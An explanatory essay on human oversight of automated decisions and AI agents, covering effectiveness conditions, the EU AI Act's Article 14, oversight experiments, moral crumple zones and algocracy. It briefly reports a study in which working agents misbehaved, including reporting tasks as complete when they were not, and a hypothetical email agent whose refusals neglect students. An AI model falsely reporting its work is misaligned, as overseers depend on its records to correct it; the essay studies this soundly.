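Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

1. Causal power: they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation in which they are deciding.
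3. Self-control: they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out.
4. Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Suppose again that the missed payment on Marta's credit record belongs to someone else, and that she would have got the loan without it. Pavel, who oversees the lender's formula, can correct the mistake only if he meets all four conditions.

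The person overseeing a lender's automated decisions lacks causal power if his screen has a "disagree" button but the lender sends the refusal whatever he clicks. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. A button that works but halts all lending for the afternoon is a real option, though an unattractive one.

If the button works but Pavel sees only Marta's score, he lacks epistemic access. His screen doesn't show that a missed payment lowered the score or that she has written to dispute it.

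Pavel may have the button and the letter but lack self-control, because this is the two-hundredth file of a dull afternoon and his mind has wandered. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight fails if the job is so uneventful that a normal person can't stay attentive. The lender is then more at fault than Pavel, because it designed the job.

Finally, he may notice the mistake and leave it. If the lender cuts his bonus when a borrower he approved fails to repay, but never when he refuses someone who would have repaid, he has a reason to let the system's refusals stand. Making overseers accountable can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may stop overriding, even when they think the system is wrong, if they doubt they could justify the override.

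Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as the requirements for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Pavel is responsible for Marta's refusal if he ignored her letter to protect his bonus, but not if his button did nothing.

### What the overseer has to understand

Epistemic access requires much less than understanding the code. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene, what each intervention would do, and which result would be best. They can be unsure or even ignorant about other things, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.

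To catch Marta's error, Pavel has to know that the score predicts repayment, that it relies on records that sometimes contain other people's debts, and which facts went into her score. He also has to know how to correct a record and whether the lender will then recalculate the score. He doesn't need to know that the formula subtracts eight points for a missed payment.

To catch discrimination, an overseer would need figures for many applicants instead of one file. They would also need to know what counts as unfair treatment, which is why Sterz and colleagues include some knowledge of norms and culture. How much an overseer must understand therefore depends on which risks the deployer has asked them to reduce.

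This condition is arguably almost circular, since an overseer knows enough when they know enough to succeed. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness on the grounds that overseeing a factory robot takes different knowledge from overseeing an admissions system, and they don't say how much is enough in each case. A regulator could still use their conditions as a checklist to find out that Pavel has never seen the records behind a score, but not to decide whether two days of training were enough.

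### Dividing oversight between people

Pavel sees one file at a time, so he can't easily notice a problem that shows only across thousands. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose dividing oversight between several roles. Their paper grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computing, law, psychology and philosophy at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

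They define human oversight as deliberate activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given someone the job and trained them for it, so a clerk who happens to spot an error is not overseeing the system.

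Gaube and colleagues separate the task, such as diagnosing a patient or deciding on a loan, from the oversight of that task. They then divide oversight into at least three layers:

| Layer | What overseers do | In a hospital | At Marta's lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient | Pavel corrects Marta's record |
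| Systemic | Look for patterns and change the system or how people use it | A designer notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the model | An analyst finds that one supplier's records contain many errors |
| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | A compliance officer suspends a score that disadvantages women |

The layers help only if information passes between them. Pavel may correct the same kind of error every week, but unless he reports it, the analyst won't learn that the supplier is unreliable. Dividing the work can also spread responsibility so thinly that no one takes charge, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

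They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, whereas Sterz and colleagues ask whether a person is in a position to reduce risk. The two tests can give different answers. Pavel might seem to meet all four conditions and still overturn more good decisions than bad ones, and the lender would find this out only by comparing results with and without him.

### What the AI Act requires

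Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

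- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

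Article 14 mostly requires people on the loop, but it is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, which puts them in the loop. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

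The Act doesn't require overseers to understand the code, and its list largely fits the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. But they point out that the list covers the system's output and never mentions its input, where the mistake about Marta was. The list also barely covers what motivates overseers. A lender could give Pavel good training and a working override, but still pay him in a way that discourages him from using it.

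The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of Article 14, but postponed it to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The official explanation is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

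The listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary email assistant probably isn't among them, though one that screened job applicants might be. The research leader may therefore have no duty under Article 14 or 26 to oversee her agent, and the students who write to her would have to rely on her choosing to do so.

### Why approving every step defeats an agent

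She could insist on approving everything the agent does. But if it handles 40 items an hour for eight hours and she spends a minute on each, she will need more than five hours a day, which leaves little reason to use the agent. If she speeds up, she will end up approving items unread, like Pavel signing letters. She could instead review a monthly summary, but by then the replies will have gone out, and the summary may not show what she cares about.

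Baum and colleagues conclude that agents need anticipatory oversight as well. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided supervising machines into planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is to monitor closely without losing the benefit of having it. Supervisors therefore have to do more of their work before the machine starts and after it finishes.

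Managers already treat their staff this way, setting goals and limits, leaving people to work, and assessing the results. But a human secretary picks up much of what matters from colleagues and can ask when something is unclear. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can count on an AI agent to learn this way, so the person in charge has to write down the values and commitments that a human secretary would absorb. In the language of meaningful human control, these are that person's distal reasons.

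They call the resulting document a normative agenda. For the research leader, it would contain four kinds of instruction:

- purposes, such as keeping her projects moving and her students well supervised
- boundaries, such as never sending an unpublished manuscript outside the group
- considerations to weigh when no rule settles a case, such as her duty to her students
- triggers for handing a message to her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request or a worrying pattern of refusals

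Fixed rules would not be enough, because her preferences have exceptions. She may be happy for the agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. She can't foresee every such case, so the agent also needs to know why she usually declines journalists.

After the agent has worked for a while, she reads its records and revises the agenda, and the cycle begins again. If she never looked at what the agent did, she would not count as an overseer under Baum and Laux's definition, however good her agenda was, because she would not be monitoring anything.

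### How reasonable refusals add up to neglected students

Baum and colleagues imagine a week in which the research leader's agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines. The slot is taken, the sender is unfamiliar, or the topic is minor. But most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the time.

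Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the agenda tells the agent to keep existing appointments and decline any request that arrives less than two days ahead:

| Who asked | Requests | At short notice | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Journalists | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Students | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The agent has declined 80 per cent of the students and about 13 per cent of everyone else, under a rule that doesn't mention students. If the research leader checked three refusals at random, she would probably approve of all three. A report that the agent had declined 10 of 25 requests wouldn't alarm her either. She would see the problem only if she sorted the refusals by who had asked, which she might not think to do unless she suspected something.

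Once she has seen it, she can add that students' requests matter more than punctual planning, reserve two hours a week for late ones, and have the agent alert her when it declines more than a quarter of them. Baum and colleagues think that she also learns something about her own values from reviews like this. She already thought being available to students was important but had never needed to write that down.

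However, eight students have already gone without a meeting. The agenda can prevent only problems that she foresaw, and she found this one by looking back. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated cases before using it. If she ran the agent on last term's mail without letting it send anything, she might discover the pattern before it hurt anyone, but only if she looked at the right comparison.

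### Who owes the students an answer

Baum and colleagues think the research leader would owe an explanation to a neglected student who asked for one, even if the leader had done nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability. It depends on her role and on her having had the chance to take precautions, whether or not she could have foreseen this particular harm.

She can owe an answer for the refusals without deserving blame for them. She might justify them by showing that they were right in the circumstances, or admit that they were wrong but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known how late students tend to write. She is open to blame only if she can do neither, for instance because she never read the records.

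If the research leader had clearly told the agent to put students first and it failed to do so, its provider would owe an answer too. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for one party means less for the others. Neither she nor the provider could dismiss the student by saying the other was responsible.

This closes one kind of responsibility gap, since someone will always have to explain. It doesn't settle who must compensate the student. For a student who has already missed a deadline, an explanation is also worth less than a meeting beforehand would have been.

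### Objections to setting the agenda in advance

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda could create an illusion of control. An organisation could write one, hold regular reviews and keep careful records without changing anything the agent does. They say their account doesn't prevent this but makes it easier to identify. An agenda that gives reasons differs from a box-ticking list, a real review looks for patterns across many actions, and the person in charge remains answerable even if the paperwork is perfect.

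The reply is only partly convincing. A company can write down admirable reasons as easily as empty rules, so someone has to compare those reasons with what the agent did. If only the company sees the records, it can keep up the illusion. The students would need access to the figures, or an independent person to inspect them on their behalf.

Moral luck is another difficulty. Two research leaders might write identical agendas with equal care, but one leader's agent neglects students who write at the last minute, while the other leader's students plan ahead and none are neglected. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, and that luck affects only whether they will need a justification or an excuse. This protects the unlucky leader from automatic blame. In practice, though, nobody will ask the lucky leader to explain anything, and once the harm is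 known, people may find it hard to believe that the unlucky one could not have foreseen it.

Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal takes a lot of time and attention. They write that an unsupported person will fail at it even with well-designed software, and that the people affected need recognised standing and resources to challenge what an agent does. The time required may be the most serious problem, because people use email agents to save time. A research leader with a spare hour each week to study refusals may be less tempted to get an agent than one without. Better tools could shorten the work, for example by automatically sorting refusals by sender, but she would still have to decide which patterns matter.

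The proposal also requires software that can follow reasons with exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and respond promptly when she revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents can do this. They cite a study in which researchers tried to make working agents misbehave and found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. False reports are especially damaging here because the research leader relies on the agent's records to find out what it did. Baum and colleagues conclude that, for high-risk uses, deployers should wait until agents meet these requirements, but they leave open whether going ahead would break Article 14.

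Waiting is sensible where a mistake could lead to someone losing a job or being refused a loan. For an inbox, the research leader could reasonably start with a narrower agent that proposes meeting times but can't decline anyone, and give it more freedom as its records prove reliable.

Finally, Baum and colleagues restrict their account to one person in charge of one or more agents, and say it needs further work before it can cover institutions, several people sharing oversight, or agents that negotiate with each other. This leaves out Marta's lender, where managers, analysts and loan officers would all have a say in the agenda. It may soon also leave out the research leader. If her collaborators' agents learn to book her time weeks ahead, they could fill her diary before any student writes to her, even though no one's agenda included crowding students out.

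## Whether human oversight works

Governments often let agencies use algorithms for serious decisions if a person can overrule the algorithm. In most cases, this protects the public only if overseers correct more mistakes than they add. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that lawmakers had mostly assumed that overseers do. Most of the evidence gives little support to that assumption.

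### What 41 policies assumed

Ben Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers about controversial American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion. Canada, for instance, requires a human to have the final say in federal agency decisions that are likely to have a high impact. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of them defines the term precisely, but they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

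Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what oversight requires of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on every one. People with real discretion often overrule algorithms when they shouldn't, and explanations can make them trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt algorithms nobody should use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence,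 and telling judges to use their discretion doesn't make a score that can change sentences more accurate.

Green would rely instead on institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the task, and provide experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Decisions that call for a lot of individual judgement would stay mainly with humans. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became.

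### How an overseer can add errors

An invented example shows how a fairly careful overseer can introduce more errors than they correct. Pavel, the loan officer, reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 50 are wrong. He corrects 60 per cent of the errors, leaving 20. He also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 48 errors. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 68.

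Pavel helps only if he removes more errors than he adds. He removes 30, so he must wrongly overturn fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2 per cent. That means more than half of his overrides must be right, but only 30 of about 78 are.

The result depends heavily on how good the system is. If Pavel keeps the same habits, he greatly improves a poor system and spoils a good one:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000, before Pavel | After Pavel | He helps if he wrongly overturns less than |
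|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 15% of correct decisions |
| 50 | about 68 | about 3.2% |
| 10 | about 54 | about 0.6% |

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If each of the system's original errors did twice as much harm as each of Pavel's, he would be worth having even in the middle case, because total harm would fall from 100 units to about 88. The lender can't know whether he reduces harm unless it checks which of his overrides were right.

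Counting overrides is not enough to show whether oversight works, and it can encourage unnecessary ones. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. But a perfect overseer of a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would agree with it 99 per cent of the time. If a lender told Pavel to disagree more often to satisfy a regulator, he would probably have to overturn good decisions.

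### Boredom, deference and bias

Engineers knew about some of these problems long before governments used predictive algorithms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plant operators, who watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

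Operators also lose skills they don't use, so someone who has to take over in an emergency may be out of practice just when the job is hardest. A company usually automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She suggested automatic alarms, practice on simulators and a short period of manual control in each shift. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since they would get the least practice at work.

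Pavel has a steady stream of files, so boredom may be less of a problem for him than deferring to the system. Automation bias covers both following a system's bad advice and failing to act because the system gave no warning. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. Summarizing this and related work, Green says that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually misjudge when to depart from the advice and show racial bias in how they use it.

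A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In another experiment that Green cites, with 2,140 members of the public, a score made participants in a simulated court more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In a simulated government loan programme, it made participants more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. An overseer could therefore correct some of the algorithm's predictions and still make decisions that fit the law's aims less well than they would without the score.

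Real judges often defer too little to algorithms. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants. A study described by ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, found that judges would have jailed far fewer people, with no loss of public safety, if they had followed the algorithm. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

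Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would filter out discriminatory advice from an AI system. In their experiment, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, and did so in about 55 per cent of cases.

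These professionals rejected the advice almost half the time, but they did not reject discriminatory advice in particular. They tended to accept recommendations that matched their own prejudices, and especially favoured candidates similar to themselves. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission team that reported the findings, using the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. Correcting the system did more to reduce this kind of harm than having a person oversee it.

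### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which measures a gap in standard deviations, with 0.2 conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came mainly from tasks where people chose between set options, as most overseers do.

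Which of the two was better alone made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this well, because it used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
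|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a problem for an agency that buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, since letting the staff make the final decision in that situation reduces accuracy on average.

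In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new review covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. The results are similar. People do better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

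Most of these experiments differ from oversight because, in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. An overseer who steps in only occasionally has fewer chances to spoil a good decision, but also less practice. Average accuracy leaves out some things people want from an overseer, such as stopping a rare disaster or being able to answer for the result.

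### Overseers at work

More recent studies have examined the overseer's job. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. In each emergency, they had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. An AI system ruled out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group.

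Participants offered only one action chose correctly more often and faster than those offered more, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Cutting the options from six to two made no significant difference to accuracy or to how responsible people felt. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Accuracy improved only when the human had almost nothing left to decide, and the drone could then have chosen the action itself. If a law requires a human so that someone is responsible, giving that person a single button doesn't achieve this, and participants were probably right to feel less responsible for pressing it.

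Checking everything is not much better. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline answers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as first a problem of organising work, and then one of designing screens.

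Better interfaces can help up to a point. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months. Their job included reviewing at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students who used it, and giving feedback on the assistant's answers. The tutors found the work repetitive and lonely. In the final weeks, a filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples with other tutors made it less isolating.

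But the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first and used it to update the assistant only once, which no interface could have fixed. The study examined the tutors' experience, not how many bad answers they caught, so it can't show that more contented overseers are more effective.

Software developers have more expertise than most overseers and can often test what an AI agent has produced. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits on an agent before it started, planned the work with it, watched it, and reviewed the result. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing the tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.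 Relying on the tests saves time, but the interviews can't show how many faults got through.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such shortcuts will get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking its user for permission, the user stops reading the requests, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it. Someone who learns a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to office work, with the added difficulty that an agent produces far more material than a person can read.

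Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users stop and think at important steps, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. They base their argument on other people's research, some of it preliminary. Their claim about fatigue is plausible, but it is still uncertain how quickly experienced people lose their judgement from supervising agents.

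### Who takes the blame

A human overseer may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it rather than the operator.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline blamed "human error". But a valve had jammed open, managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a crucial tank. Elish accepts that the operators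 made mistakes, but argues that people who look only at those mistakes overlook the managers, designers and regulators who made them likely.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame, but Bainbridge had explained 35 years before the crash why a company shouldn't rely on someone to stay alert in a job like hers.

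Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they were not the ones who decided that the department would use the software.

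Unlike a responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, a moral crumple zone puts most of the blame on the wrong person. Employers can create a crumple zone unintentionally by giving someone the title of overseer but not the time or power to do the job.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accuse people who promote AI systems of exploiting how reassuring "human in the loop" sounds. Like greenwashing, humanwashing uses flattering language to hide uncomfortable facts. Wilson and colleagues also think "loop" is the wrong word. A person controlling a robot remotely is in a real loop, because the robot sends back information and receives new instructions, whereas a lending decision normally goes to the applicant and nothing has to come back to the system.

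They suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have on decisions, and what evidence shows that effect. If no effect is evident, they say, the claim of human oversight is probably humanwashing. These are good questions to ask a lender that advertises its human reviewers. But the overseer of a very accurate system may rarely have a reason to change a decision, so a lender should be able to answer with test results instead of a count of overrides.

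### Where oversight has improved decisions

Child welfare offers one of the best examples of oversight working outside a laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. Green acknowledges an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, particularly when the score underestimated the risk to a child. Disparities between groups were also smaller than if the algorithm had decided alone, apparently because staff considered things the score left out.

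The benefit can be large. In the bird experiment, people and AI together were right 17 percentage points more often than the AI alone. In both cases the overseers could add either skill at the task or information the system lacked. Someone who is worse than the system at the task and sees only its output has little chance of improving the results.

Overseers also do better if they form their own view first. Green recommends asking people for a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's advice, and cites Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) among the evidence that this improves results. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who had written down their own estimates were better at correcting the model's mistakes. However, the overseer has to work through every case, which takes time and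 removes much of the saving that led the employer to automate.

Some measures help with bias. ZEW describes an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar benefit in simulated parole decisions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which people choosing between equally qualified candidates tended to copy the AI's racial bias. Their bias fell by 13 per cent when they first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, which is a useful reduction for a short exercise but left most of the bias in place.

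Dividing a task between a person and an AI may help more than having the person check all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain was not statistically significant. The 2026 update found significantly better results in studies with some division of labour, but the studies differed in many other ways that could explain this. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend controlled experiments to find out the cause.

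### Testing overseers before relying on them

Most of the evidence since 2022 supports Green's first objection. The European experiment especially weakens the case for the policies, because it tested professionals of the kind the law relies on. Allegheny County is the main exception, and it suggests that whether oversight works depends on who the overseers are and what job they are given. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight also support this view, since many of the people who failed had too little time, information or power to succeed.

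One reply to Green is that an agency may have to choose between staff with an algorithm and staff without one. Both meta-analyses found that people did better with AI than alone, so imperfect oversight of a decent system may still be an improvement. Green could accept this, because the proposal lets an agency use an algorithm once it has shown that staff make better decisions with it. But this reply doesn't answer the objection that some systems are unjust even when accurate. A well-trained officer who catches every false match would make facial recognition more accurate, and perhaps make it harder to argue against using it at all.

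Institutional oversight also relies on people who could fail. A city council might approve a bad algorithm because it was cheap, or because nobody on the council understood the experiment. But councillors have weeks rather than seconds to decide, and can hear from critics. Unlike Pavel, they can also refuse the whole system.

The most practical part of the proposal is its demand for evidence. The Parliament Magazine's article also argued for tests before the EU had finished the AI Act, but Article 14 of the Act sets no pass mark for overseers. A lender could run such a test by giving its loan officers old applications whose correct outcome it knew, some with wrong recommendations, and comparing the errors made with and without the officers' review. The officers would need realistic working conditions, because one who knows that an examiner has planted mistakes will look harder than one with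 200 files to finish. Slipping false recommendations into the daily work would solve that problem, but Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

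## Control by the public and its institutions

A lender that tested its loan officers could keep bad results to itself. Neither Marta nor any other applicant acting alone has the authority to demand the figures. A legislature could make the lender publish them, and a regulator could act on them. Many political theorists therefore think that control over automated systems belongs to people collectively. On this view, few individuals need to understand a system, as long as institutions answerable to everyone else do. Naur also wanted computing to be an ordinary democratic matter, but he thought the whole population had to study it first.

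### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, doubts that public institutions can keep this kind of control once they rely on software themselves. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in those decisions. A benefits office staffed by human officials could therefore be an algocracy.

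His model is the philosopher David Estlund's argument about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. If only the results of a decision matter, and some people are better at getting good results, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund thinks they should not, because citizens are entitled to reasons they can understand. Danaher puts software in the experts' place:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it.
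2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here means the right to exercise authority over people. The first premise would fail if good results alone gave a government that right. Danaher answers that an inquiry that treated witnesses cruelly would be wrong even if the cruelty made its findings more accurate. He accepts that results also matter, because a respectful procedure that reliably led to disaster would be no better.

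To support the second premise, Danaher describes Amazon warehouses where software assigns each new item to any free shelf space, so books might end up beside kettles. The method wastes less and moves stock faster, and the workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears the same will happen with public decisions, because there will be a good reason for each step towards a more complex system.

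If a tax office told citizens only that its software picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, Danaher thinks it would show too little respect for people over whom it has coercive power. He thinks they must be able to examine the factors that the software uses, though not in fine detail. He expects governments to struggle to offer even that, because of the secrecy and inscrutable models that Burrell described, and because new software runs on top of older software that other people wrote. These obstacles don't prove that this is impossible. A tax office could choose a simpler model, publish its factors and accept that it would catch fewer evaders.

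Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms. An understaffed tax office may need them to raise money for public services, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automated selection can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher notes that designers can build in their own biases, but thinks careful designers could filter some of these out. He treats the loss of comprehension as a harm to weigh against such benefits.

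Danaher is pessimistic about reducing this drawback. If the law insisted on human review, judges and citizens would depend on experts to tell them what the software had done and would rarely dare to challenge them, so algocracy would turn into epistocracy, or rule by experts. Giving everyone an AI assistant to explain other systems is far more practical now than when he wrote, but it has a similar weakness. Someone else has to build the assistant, and a person who follows its advice may understand no more than before.

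This is a serious problem for anyone who wants institutions to understand these systems on the public's behalf. But people can use experts without being ruled by them. A judge who hears one statistician for the lender and another for the applicant may notice that one of them can't answer a question, even if she couldn't have thought of the question herself. She loses this protection if everyone who understands the system works for the lender.

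Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity is not wrong in itself but makes government illegitimate when it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public. Software does not seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument. They may not need one yet, because people still decide which software a government uses. An agency that cannot explain why it stopped someone's benefits has failed in its own duty to that person, whether or not the software has any duties.

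The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) identifies a different loss, that of the friction created when officials disagree with each other and sometimes resist. The founders of the United States relied on this friction to check concentrated power. A government that needs thousands of clerks to carry out a cruel policy risks some of them refusing or talking to a journalist. If software does the clerks' work, a small group can carry out the policy, and the public loses this safeguard even if it understands the software perfectly.

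### Why transparency does not end domination

Republican political philosophers (unrelated to the American party) call a person dominated if others have the power to interfere with her at will. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree because she depends on his continued goodwill.

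A woman who earns her living from videos on a platform can be in a milder version of this position. The platform has always treated her well, but it could halve her audience tomorrow without asking anyone, so she hesitates to criticise it. She may lose some of her freedom to speak even if the platform never interferes.

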